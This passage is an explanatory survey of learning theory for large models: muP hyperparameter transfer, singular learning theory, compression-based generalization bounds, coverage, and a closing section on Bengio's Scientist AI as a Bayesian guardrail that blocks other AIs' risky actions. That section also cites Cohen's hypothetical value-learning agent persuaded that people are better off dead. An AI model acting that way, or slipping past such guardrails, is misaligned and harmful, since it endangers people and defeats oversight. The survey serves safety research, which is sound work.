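The rules help developers choose hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that they fix before training. A developer can try hundreds of learning rates on a small model but not on a very large one. *Tensor Programs V* uses an analogy to explain how a limit can help. Suppose we add up n random numbers with variance 1 and multiply the sum by a constant c so that its typical size is 1. The right value of c is 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.01 for 10,000, so copying c from the small problem to the large one gives a result ten times too big. If we write c as α/√n, then α = 1 is right for both. μP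 rewrites a network's hyperparameters in a similar way, so that their best values stabilize as the network gets wider.

Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned the training settings on a model with about 40 million parameters, then used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model once. The large model beat the published GPT-3 model of the same size on most of the tests and was comparable to one twice as large.

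Part of that improvement may have had other causes. The team retrained the original 6.7-billion-parameter model for comparison and got a validation loss of 2.03, against 1.98 for the model with transferred settings. But they had mistakenly given the retrained model a different form of attention, and they ran the new model at higher numerical precision to stop it from diverging. A test on BERT, an older language model, is better evidence that transfer works. When settings were copied from a 13-million-parameter model to a 350-million-parameter one without μP, training diverged. With μP, the larger model reached a loss of 1.68, against 1.73 for a well-tuned baseline.

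Some settings did not transfer. The best amount of regularisation, which limits overfitting, depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model. The best spread of starting parameters was stable across widths but not across depths.

### Why the best settings converge before the loss does

Reusing a small model's best learning rate for a large model is useful only if, at the small model's width, the best learning rate is already close to its infinite-width limit while the loss is still far from its own. If the loss were also close to its limit, there would be no need for the large model. *Tensor Programs V* did not explain why the learning rate would converge sooner than the loss.

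*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) states the condition in terms of rates. Suppose that at width n the lowest achievable loss is n^−a above its infinite-width value, and the log of the best learning rate differs from its infinite-width value by n^−b. The curve of loss against learning rate is flat around its minimum, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss by roughly the square of that error, or n^−2b. Transfer is "fast" if this increase shrinks faster than n^−a, which requires 2b > a.

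For example, at a width of 256 with a = 1/2, the loss gap is 0.063. Using the small model's learning rate adds only 0.004 to the loss if b is also 1/2, but 0.11 if b is 0.2, which is more than the whole gap. The best learning rate converges in both cases, so a proof of convergence alone does not show that transfer is worthwhile.

Proofs so far cover very simple networks. Hayou proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) that the best learning rate converges for deep linear networks, whose units only add and multiply, when every step uses the full dataset. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) also studies linear networks, but with width and training length growing together, which is closer to what developers do.

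### Transfer often works for reasons outside the theory

μP's derivation assumes that the number of training steps stays finite while the width goes to infinity. Practical runs take many more steps than their networks have units per layer, as Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out. The derivation also assumes a fixed dataset, and that each update lines up fully with the activity it acts on.

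Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested that last assumption in models of up to a billion parameters. Random starting weights do not line up with a layer's inputs, but according to the theory, the updates do. If so, an update of a given size relative to the weights changes the output √m times as much when the layer is m times as wide. μP therefore shrinks relative updates by a factor of √m.

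The measurements matched this assumption only briefly, at the start of training. Soon a relative update of a given size had about the same effect at every width, partly because batches are large compared with the width of real networks, so from then on μP's smaller updates for wide networks are a mistake.

Weight decay corrects the mistake. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and once this shrinkage balances the growth from training, the relative size of the updates is proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the decay strength. μP divides the learning rate by m. "Independent" weight decay multiplies the decay strength by m, so the product and the relative updates stay constant. With ordinary weight decay, a network 16 times as wide gets relative updates a quarter of the size, and transfer is poor in long runs. Kosson and colleagues conclude that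 μP acts mainly as a warm-up, a period of small steps at the start of training, and that developers could largely replace it with an explicit warm-up.

Kalra and Barkeshli tested which of μP's rules matter by training networks with all 16 combinations of the four differences they identified between μP and the standard rules. Nearly all of the benefit came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. A hidden unit adds up n inputs, so its weights need smaller steps as n grows. The embedding layer only looks up a row of the table, so its steps don't need to shrink, but the standard rules shrink them anyway, which makes training unstable. Raising that one learning rate made the standard rules transfer about as well as μP.

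This is consistent with the finding about weight decay, since Kalra and Barkeshli used independent weight decay throughout. But they also found that when the number of tokens grows with the number of parameters, weight decay makes a large model's loss more sensitive to errors in the transferred learning rate.

Results from other architectures fit this account. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that the same learning rate was best at widths of 256 and 1,024, with or without weight decay. But these runs lasted 2,000 steps, too short for weight decay to have its full effect at the larger width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes research in which transfer works mainly early in training and needs adjusted weight decay to last. *GQA-μP* (2026) adapts the μP rules to a memory-saving form of attention. The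 variance of the best learning rate across model sizes was 1.34 under the standard rules, 0.048 under μP, and 0.006 with additional rules for weight decay.

μP has been a good source of recipes, and developers have tested those recipes directly on finite models. This evidence supports using them, but it doesn't show that the infinite-width theory explains why they work.

### Infinite data and the learning coefficient

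Singular learning theory takes the other limit, in which the number of examples, n, goes to infinity while the network has a fixed number of parameters, d, with a prior over their values. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over more than two decades to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, and some alignment researchers hope to use it in safety arguments.

Ordinary asymptotic statistics assumes that the loss has a single best point and curves upward from it in every direction, like a bowl. With enough data, the Bayesian posterior then becomes a narrow bell curve around that point. Neural networks break both conditions. For example, if the predictions depend on two parameters only through their sum, u + v, then raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the predictions, so the best parameters form a line along which the loss is flat. *Deep Learning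 is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) argues that such flat directions also make it possible for networks with huge numbers of parameters to generalise.

Watanabe's theory uses volume in place of the bell curve. The volume of parameter settings whose excess loss is below a small ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For a bowl with two parameters, this region is an ellipse with area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For the valley, it is a strip with width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the ellipse's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10. A bowl with d parameters has λ = d/2. Each direction in which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola lowers λ, and a completely flat direction adds nothing to it.

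Training rarely finds the best parameters overall, so researchers usually use the local learning coefficient to measure the volume around the point that training reached. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives its definition.

The theory's central result is the free energy formula. For large n, the free energy of a region of parameter space is approximately

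F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. The posterior favours regions with low free energy, and the odds between two regions are e raised to the difference in F. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, explain the second term as the cost, in nats, of specifying the parameters precisely enough to encode n examples well. A Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on the next example is about λ/n, so the theory provides a rate as well as a limit.

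### A choice between two solutions

Suppose a network can settle on either of two solutions. The accurate one has a loss that is lower by 0.001 nats per example, but its learning coefficient is higher by 50. With unlimited data the accurate solution wins, because nL grows faster than λ ln n. At a finite n, the posterior favours it only if

0.001 × n > 50 × ln n

which holds above roughly 670,000 examples.

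| Examples | Accurate solution's advantage in loss (nats) | Simple solution's advantage in complexity (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 806 |

The odds are e^476 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 100,000 examples and e^309 to 1 against it at a million. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference for simplicity "internal model selection", since the choice is between solutions within one network. The infinite-data limit alone gives the wrong answer for every training set between a few examples and 670,000. The correction to the limit, λ ln n, produces the prediction for finite data.

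The accuracy of that prediction depends on the terms left out of the formula, including a constant that does not grow with n. If the constant favoured the simple solution by 1,000 nats, the switch would come at about 1.7 million examples. If it favoured the accurate solution by 1,000 nats, the simple one would never be preferred. A constant of this size is not extreme, because in a network with a million parameters it is only a thousandth of a nat per parameter.

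### Trained networks are not samples from the posterior

The free energy formula describes Bayesian updating, but developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss on small batches of data. SGD could get stuck in a region where the posterior would no longer concentrate.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares the Bayesian posterior with training in a very small network. As data accumulate, the posterior can switch from one solution to another, but these switches need not correspond to switches during training, because a barrier of high loss may separate the solutions. One switch in the posterior never appeared in training. The paper proposes a weaker link, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", in which every switch seen during training corresponds to a possible switch in the posterior.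 It also notes that the constant terms can matter when n is small.

A similar problem arises in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian theory of how attention heads learn to copy. The theory first takes training time to infinity and then removes the random noise. Ordinary training has no such noise from the start, so it can get stuck in a poor solution that a noisy process would eventually leave. The theory matched training only after the researchers discarded the runs that got stuck.

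Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, offer a more general reply. They model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and derive that, for reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior adjusted for which parameters it can reach. This gives some support for using the theory near a trained solution, but it does not show which solution training reaches, and the simple and accurate solutions in the example could be far apart.

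Many proponents make a more modest claim. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) grants that SGD need not find the most probable parameters but calls the theory a useful guide to how networks develop. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) cites growing experimental evidence that SGD does find highly singular solutions. Whether the theory applies to language models therefore has to be tested by measurement.

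### Finite data and nearly flat directions

A second objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian learner. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formula may not be guaranteed to hold until the number of examples is exponential in the number of parameters. He adds that such worst cases are often harmless in practice, so his argument rests more on the theory's requirement that some directions be exactly flat.

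A very slight upward slope along the valley's floor is enough to change λ. If the excess loss is (u + v)² + 0.000001 × (u − v)², the valley becomes a bowl and λ is 1 rather than 1/2. But with 10,000 examples, changing u − v from 0 to 1 raises the total loss by only 0.01 nats, which is far too little to detect. The learner behaves as if λ were 1/2 until it has around a million examples, so the exact limit gives the wrong coefficient for any smaller dataset.

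One reply is to measure an effective λ at the relevant scale and ignore directions that are too flat to matter there. This works if steep and flat directions are clearly separate, which Vaintrob doubts is true of real networks. His example is splitting a weight matrix into two smaller ones. In trained networks, the strengths of a matrix's components (its singular values) fall off gradually, as a power law, with no obvious cutoff. He calculates that treating the weak components as zero then gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong growth rate.

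His other example is a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A different theory predicts this network's free energy, and experiments confirm the prediction. The leading term of the free energy comes from how the parameters of each neuron are distributed, rather than from any singular point. Vaintrob still values much of the experimental work done under the name of singular learning theory, but he thinks it measures general statistical properties of Bayesian learning that don't depend on the theory's limit.

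Measurements on Pythia-1B support his doubt about a clear separation. Ji and colleagues computed how steeply the loss rises in different directions for 144 components of the model, at 154 points in training. Their estimate of λ depends on a setting that acts like the amount of data, because raising it brings shallower directions into the count. A hundredfold increase in the setting raised the estimate about sixteenfold, because the curvatures form a continuous range. The estimate would have leveled off if λ were a definite number at these scales.

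Where the model's predictions stay almost the same, the loss was very close to quadratic. In a test at one value of the setting, higher-order terms typically changed the estimate by only 0.03%. Pythia-1B is far from the ordinary statistical ideal because its loss is nearly flat in so many directions, not because the loss stops being quadratic near the trained parameters.

### Text is not a series of independent examples

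The basic theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Urdshals and colleagues call this a severe weakness for language, since each token depends on the ones before it. They address this by counting each chunk of text that fills the model's context window as one example, which is reasonable if the training software feeds in the chunks in random order.

The earlier calculation depends heavily on whether the difference in loss is measured per example or per token. Each example fills Pythia's context window of 2,048 tokens, so 670,000 examples are 1.4 billion tokens, and 0.001 nats per example is only half a millionth of a nat per token. If the two solutions differed by 0.001 nats per token instead, the accurate one would be favored after about 116 examples, which is far too few to trust a formula about large n.

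Counting chunks also doesn't extend the theory to later stages of training. Urdshals and colleagues say the theory does not yet explain abilities gained through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or even a pretrained model's abilities beyond compressing text.

In a related dispute, Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain generalisation at all. His example is a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that can represent only polynomials of degree four. It has more parameters than it needs and the theory applies to it, but it would predict badly on data from any other kind of function, however low its learning coefficient. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that most people care about a question concerning finite samples, that the theory answers a different one, and that research on finite samples could also count as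 part of learning theory for singular models. He defends the mathematics but concedes most of Skalse's point about finite samples.

### Estimating the coefficient in language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer. The usual method adds noise to the parameters while keeping them near their trained values, then measures the average rise in loss. Urdshals and colleagues applied it to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and got estimates in the hundreds. If ordinary statistics applied, λ for the largest model would be 3.45 billion.

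They checked their estimates of λ by compressing the models. A solution with a low λ occupies a large volume, so rounding its parameters should raise its loss less. At many points in training, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. Over much of the training, the number of rounding levels needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98).

This is less impressive than it sounds, because both quantities also rise with training time, and two smoothly rising curves often fit a line well. The absolute numbers also don't match the theory. Its rough formula for the bits needed per parameter, (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε), gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit for λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, whereas storing each parameter as one of two values already takes a whole bit. Urdshals and colleagues accept that the estimates are probably far from the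 true values and change with the sampler's settings, so they compare only stages of the same model, with the same settings.

Even those comparisons may measure something else. Ji and colleagues found that at standard settings the sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When the sampler was pulled back toward its starting point strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. They confined sampling to the region where the model's predictions stay stable, and compared the results with the effect of removing each component from the network.

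At the end of training, components with higher estimates of λ tended to matter more for matching brackets (a rank correlation of 0.64), but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's total curvature also correlated with changes in its importance, typically at 0.51. But replacing the component's own importance with the median across all components gave 0.50, so most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

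## Error bounds for language models trained on finite data

Theories of infinite width and infinite data leave out terms that can decide what happens in a particular network. Some theorems in learning theory don't leave out these terms. Given the amount of training data and the size of the model, they provide an upper bound on the loss on new text that holds with a stated probability. The versions that work for language models rely on compression. If a model can be specified by a short description and fits a large amount of data, its fit is unlikely to be due to chance.

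### The compression bound

Suppose that someone chooses a model before seeing any data and tests it on n independent examples, and that the loss on each example lies in a range of width Δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the model's true loss (its expected loss on a new example) is more than t above its average loss on the sample. That chance is at most

exp(−2nt² / Δ²)

Training breaks the first condition because it uses the data to choose the model. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to get heads on the next toss.

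The solution is a guarantee that covers every possible model at once. Before seeing the data, we fix a code that describes each model as a string of bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. If L is the length of a model's description, Kraft's inequality ensures that the values 2^−L for all models add up to at most 1. We then allow each model a failure probability of δ × 2^−L, so the chance that the guarantee fails for even one model is at most δ. Setting Hoeffding's expression equal to this allowance and solving for t gives

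true loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The values 2^−L act as a prior that favours simple models, so researchers class this result with PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The prior doesn't have to be right. A poor choice of code makes the bound larger but not false.

Take a model that compresses to 10^9 bits, 10^12 training tokens, a loss range of 10 nats and 99% confidence. If we treat the tokens as independent for now, the penalty is

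10 × √[(6.93 × 10^8 + 4.6) / (2 × 10^12)] ≈ 0.19 nats

The 4.6 comes from the confidence level and is negligible. Cutting the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a billion would raise it only to 20.7. Halving the penalty takes four times as much data or a quarter of the bits.

A billion bits can store 250 million parameters at 4 bits each, a small number for a modern language model. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would take 280 billion bits at that precision. With its 1.4 trillion training tokens, the penalty would be 2.6 nats, which is more than the model's loss.

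### Counting documents

Neighbouring tokens are far from independent. Copying one article a thousand times multiplies the number of tokens by a thousand but adds no evidence. One solution is to count each document as a single example. If the documents in the calculation above averaged 1,000 tokens, n would fall to 10^9 and the penalty would rise from 0.19 to 5.9 nats.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than the loss from giving every token the same probability, which is 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary. Because log loss has no upper limit, they mixed each prediction with a small share of that uniform distribution, a step called prediction smoothing.

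They also had to compress the model heavily. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters so that a much shorter list of numbers determined every change from the random starting parameters. The bound for this compressed model was 8.4 nats per token, compared with a vacuous 49 for a model trained in the usual way. But the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its loss on held-out text was 7.3 nats, against 3.0 for the ordinary model.

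### Counting tokens

A different argument allows n to be the number of tokens. At each token, take the difference between the model's loss and its expected loss when the token is drawn from p given the earlier text. Given that text, this difference averages zero, however strongly the token depends on what came before. The running total of the differences is therefore a martingale, and Azuma's inequality bounds how far it is likely to be from zero, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for sums over independent examples.

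Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used this argument to obtain bounds for models that people use in practice. They compressed these models only by quantisation, which rounds the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. For the LLaMA2 models, they used 2 bits per parameter and a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens.

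| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Bound (nats per token) | Uniform guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 5.27 | 10.83 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 2.97 | 10.38 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 3.13 | 10.38 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 4.43 | 10.38 |

The largest LLaMA2 model predicts text best but has the weakest guarantee of the LLaMA2 models, because compressed size grows with the model while the corpus stays the same. To check that the bounds reflected more than simple word statistics, Lotfi and colleagues computed them for models that count short sequences of tokens. The best of these models used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. GPT-2 had a bound of 7.9 bits with four previous tokens of context and 7.6 bits with 1,024, so this bound gives little evidence that the model uses distant context well.

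The martingale argument also restricts the guarantee to contexts in the training corpus. The guarantee bounds the expected loss if the next token after each of these contexts were redrawn. If the corpus states a person's birthday once, redrawing the date after the same words would give the same date, so a model that had memorised it would do perfectly by this measure. The guarantee doesn't cover birthdays missing from the corpus.

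Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts, such as the start of a sentence, can be followed by many different tokens, so a model could not get a good bound just by memorising the corpus. They estimated the bounded quantity for several sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence, since larger models tend to do better on both. The restriction to contexts from training matters less in antibody design, where biologists modify known sequences and are often interested in those same contexts.

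### Bounds that tighten with scale

Developers usually add data as models grow, so a fixed corpus is a poor test of scaling. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss varies. If C is the compressed size in nats divided by the number of training tokens, V is the vocabulary size and Σ measures the variation in loss, their penalty is approximately

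C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by quantisation

The √(2C) term accounts for prediction smoothing. In the example with 10^9 bits and 10^12 tokens, C is 0.0007, and the new penalty is about 0.05 nats instead of 0.19, leaving quantisation aside. For a typical model with 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, C is about 0.1, and Finzi and colleagues put the total penalty at 1.8 nats. That is well below the 11 nats of uniform guessing but nearly as large as the training loss, which is around 2. The actual gap between training and test loss is tiny when a model sees each text about once.

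The bound improved with size on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits. Finzi and colleagues left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it did not quantise properly. But only the variation and quantisation terms shrank. At 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter, the other two terms add up to about 2 nats at every size. For the whole penalty to vanish, the number of bits per parameter would have to fall as models grow. Finzi and colleagues estimated from the training curves that it does, but they did not provide a working code, which the theorem requires.

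*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to encode a trained model. A student model generates candidate batches of text from a shared random seed, and a teacher model trained on real data selects one batch for the student to learn from. The code records only which candidate the teacher selected, so anyone with the code and the seed can repeat the student's training and recover it exactly. Recording each selection takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the code grows only when the student differs from the teacher, however many parameters the student has.

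With 20 tokens per parameter, the code took around 1 bit per parameter. This figure fell as a power law as models grew to a billion parameters, so the bound tightened with size. The bound is proven for each trained student, but we can only extrapolate that the penalty goes to zero if the power law continues.

For a student with 247 million parameters that read text one character at a time, the certified gap was 0.26 nats per character, or roughly 1 nat per token, since an English token is typically about four characters. The guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher model that trained on real text. Producing the code would take an impractical amount of computing, although the theorem only requires that the code exist.

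The same method shows a drawback of training repeatedly on a small corpus. When Qiu and colleagues repeated 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the code grew faster, and the bound was best after about one pass.

### The objection from uniform convergence

Compression bounds use an approach called uniform convergence, which means proving that training loss is close to true loss for every model in some class. This approach looked unpromising for neural networks in 2019, when Nagarajan and Kolter's *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* evaluated several published bounds on networks trained on handwritten digits. As the number of training images, m, increased, test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68 because they depended on the size of the network's parameters, which grew with m. The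 bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

They also proved that the approach can fail completely. Suppose each training example combines a clear signal with random noise in thousands of dimensions. Training leaves a trace of each example's noise in the classifier. These traces hardly affect predictions on new examples, whose noise is nearly unrelated, so the classifier is very accurate. Reversing the noise in every training example while keeping the signal produces a dataset exactly as likely as the original, but the same classifier gets every example in it wrong because all the traces now push its predictions the wrong way.

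A two-sided uniform convergence bound must cover such pairs of classifiers and datasets, so the error gap it guarantees is close to the maximum of 1, even if the class contains only the accurate classifiers that gradient descent produces. Nagarajan and Kolter extended the argument to PAC-Bayes bounds, but they did not rule out success with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters.

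The later bounds for language models are consistent with this result because they apply to compressed models, and compression can discard the traces that cause the problem. Qiu and colleagues' student model, for example, never trains on the real corpus. But the objection still counts against using these bounds to explain why the original, uncompressed network does well. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence can be necessary for a whole class of problems to be learnable and still fail to explain one algorithm's success on one distribution.

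A compression bound also relies on the trained model being compressible, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why training finds such simple solutions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that researchers still dispute whether simplicity explains the success of very large networks. They found that a complexity measure computed from the training run correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance on two image datasets, which supports a link between simplicity and generalization but doesn't settle its cause.

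### From average loss to correct answers

Even a tight bound on average loss permits large errors on rare types of question. Low loss also does not imply truth. If most documents on a topic repeat a myth, a model that repeats it predicts those documents well. The bound is also compatible with the minimum rate of false statements about facts seen once, because those facts may account for very few tokens. Compression may impair recall of such facts the most. When Lotfi and colleagues quantised GPT-2 models trained on number sequences, the models lost the ability to recall random sequences much sooner than sequences with a pattern.

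If a program can check answers, researchers can bound accuracy directly. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) did this for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Since the base model is fixed in advance, L only has to cover the changes from further training. They first trained a large update, then trained a student with a far smaller update to reproduce its behaviour, and rounded each of the student's new parameters to one of five values.

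At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's actual accuracy. In three of the four areas, the penalty for compressed size and limited data was 7 or 8 points with around 450,000 training questions. According to the formula, a penalty that small implies that the student's whole update fits in less than a kilobyte. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a similar construction for models that grade other models' answers.

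The derivation requires the base model to be independent of the questions. If Qwen's developers had already trained the model on some of the same public problems, it would depend on the sample and the derivation would not apply.

### Coverage

Reinforcement learning can only reward a good answer if the model sometimes produces one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that average log loss, also called cross-entropy, can be a poor guide to whether it will. They study a quantity called the coverage profile:

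Cov_N = the probability, for an answer drawn from p, that p(answer) / q(answer) ≥ N

Lower values are better. For example, if p gives an answer a probability of 50% and the model q gives it 1%, the ratio is 50, so the answer counts as missed at N = 16 but not at N = 64. Someone who draws 300 answers from the model has a 95% chance of getting this one at least once, which is enough if they can recognise a correct answer.

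A small KL divergence ensures a good coverage profile, since Cov_N is at most KL / ln(N/e). But this KL divergence is measured over the whole answer, so it can easily reach 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound on Cov_N would then fall to 0.1 only for N above 10^217.

Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The rare answer has a 61% chance of never appearing in 5,000 training examples. If it never appears, maximum likelihood gives it probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite, but the model misses only one answer in 10,000.

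Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood has this advantage more generally. For a family with d adjustable parameters, Cov_N shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not grow in proportion to the answer's length. They also construct a simple family in which the KL divergence does grow in proportion to length. Their theorem holds for finite n but leaves its constants unspecified, so unlike the compression bound, it can't certify a particular model. It also assumes realisability and perfect optimisation. They show that when a simple type of model is trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, coverage can get worse as answers get longer, and that rescaling the gradients fixes this.

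In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Choosing the saved version of the model with the lowest divergence therefore gave worse results when the model had several attempts at each problem. They got better results from a tournament between the saved versions. For each version, they measured how often each rival gave the correct text at least N times as much probability, and took the highest of these rates. They then chose the version whose highest rate was lowest. The proof for this method does not require realisability.

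Good coverage does not make a model's first answer reliable, though. Coverage is useful when p contains good answers and someone can identify them, for example by running a program's tests. If the answers can't be checked, a correct one among 300 wrong ones is of little use.

### New conditions

All these guarantees assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Zhu and colleagues say theirs fails in a new domain unless labelled examples from that domain are available. With such examples, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, without the compression penalty, because the model was fixed before anyone used them. For 10,000 independent questions, the allowance for sampling error is 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, whatever the model's size.

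A held-out test set gives the same advantage on the original distribution, so a developer who only wants to certify one model's average performance is usually better off testing the model than compressing it. But neither method gives a guarantee for conditions that nobody has sampled.

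## The Scientist AI Predictor: safety in the limit and safety during training

Nobody has sampled some of the conditions that matter most for safety, because a developer can't let an AI system cause catastrophes just to measure how often they happen. Some researchers have therefore looked for an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process given enough resources yields a system that meets a specification. One such proposal, Scientist AI, comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero. He told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

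Scientist AI would answer questions with probabilities and have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides it into a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, a neural network that works out what those theories imply for a given question. Both would be explicitly trained to match a Bayesian posterior, whereas ordinary language models update only roughly as Bayesians do. As in the compression bounds, a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its description.

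Such a system could act as a guardrail for other AI systems. When another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and the action is harmless under one but has a 40% chance of causing harm under the other. The posterior gives a risk of 20%. A model trained by maximum likelihood might settle on the harmless theory and give a risk of zero.

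The 2025 paper claims "hard safety guarantees asymptotically" as computing power increases, because the training objective has a single best solution, the posterior. It also acknowledges that with finite computing power the network may miss good theories. It compares the problem to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, since nobody can be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. The paper proposes to start the system with every theory that human scientists have suggested, and to put confidence intervals around its probabilities. These intervals can account for small errors in a theory the network has found, but probably not for a theory it never generated.

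### The most cautious plausible theory

Averaging over theories can hide a serious risk when the true theory still has low probability. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper bound on the risk instead. They assume that one theory on a finite or countably infinite list is true and has a prior probability above zero. Each theory gives probabilities for the observations and for whether a proposed action causes harm.

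If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and no two theories make identical predictions, the posterior probability of the true theory goes to 1. The guardrail doesn't wait for this. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm probability under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. For example:

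| Theory | Posterior probability | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The posterior average risk is 6.7%, but the guardrail picks theory B and uses its estimate of 50%. That is a valid upper bound if A or B is true, but too low if C is true.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that after some number of observations, N, the estimate is never too low again. The proof is short. The chosen theory has the largest product, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's, and therefore

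estimated risk ≥ true risk × (posterior of the true theory / posterior of the chosen theory)

Once the true theory is the most probable one, the ratio is at least 1. But the theorem gives no value for N, and nobody can tell when N has passed, because another theory may later overtake the one that is currently most probable. As with examples in a prompt, each observation adds, on average, to the evidence against a rival theory. If a rival starts out e^20 times more probable than the true theory and the KL divergence between the two is 0.01 nats per observation, the rival stays ahead for about 2,000 observations.

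### Asking for more than safety in the limit

Michael Cohen, a co-author of that paper, raised the problem in a 2019 forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. He had recently proved that a certain agent was "benign" in the limit, and he wanted one that was safe for its whole lifetime. He doubted that anyone could prove such safety with probability 1. An agent that learns human values from evidence could presumably learn almost any values, so some sequence of observations would convince it that people were better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny but positive probability that they will write that sequence. In the long run the rate of flipped bits settles at a low value that a competent learner can allow for, so the agent could still be safe asymptotically. Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, but he asked whether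 theorists could aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, answered that her delegative reinforcement learning already offered more. On each round, the agent either acts or hands the decision to an advisor, such as a human. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never makes an irreversible mistake and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. She proves a regret bound, which limits how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The bound includes reward lost during learning, so the agent can't satisfy it by behaving badly for a million years first.

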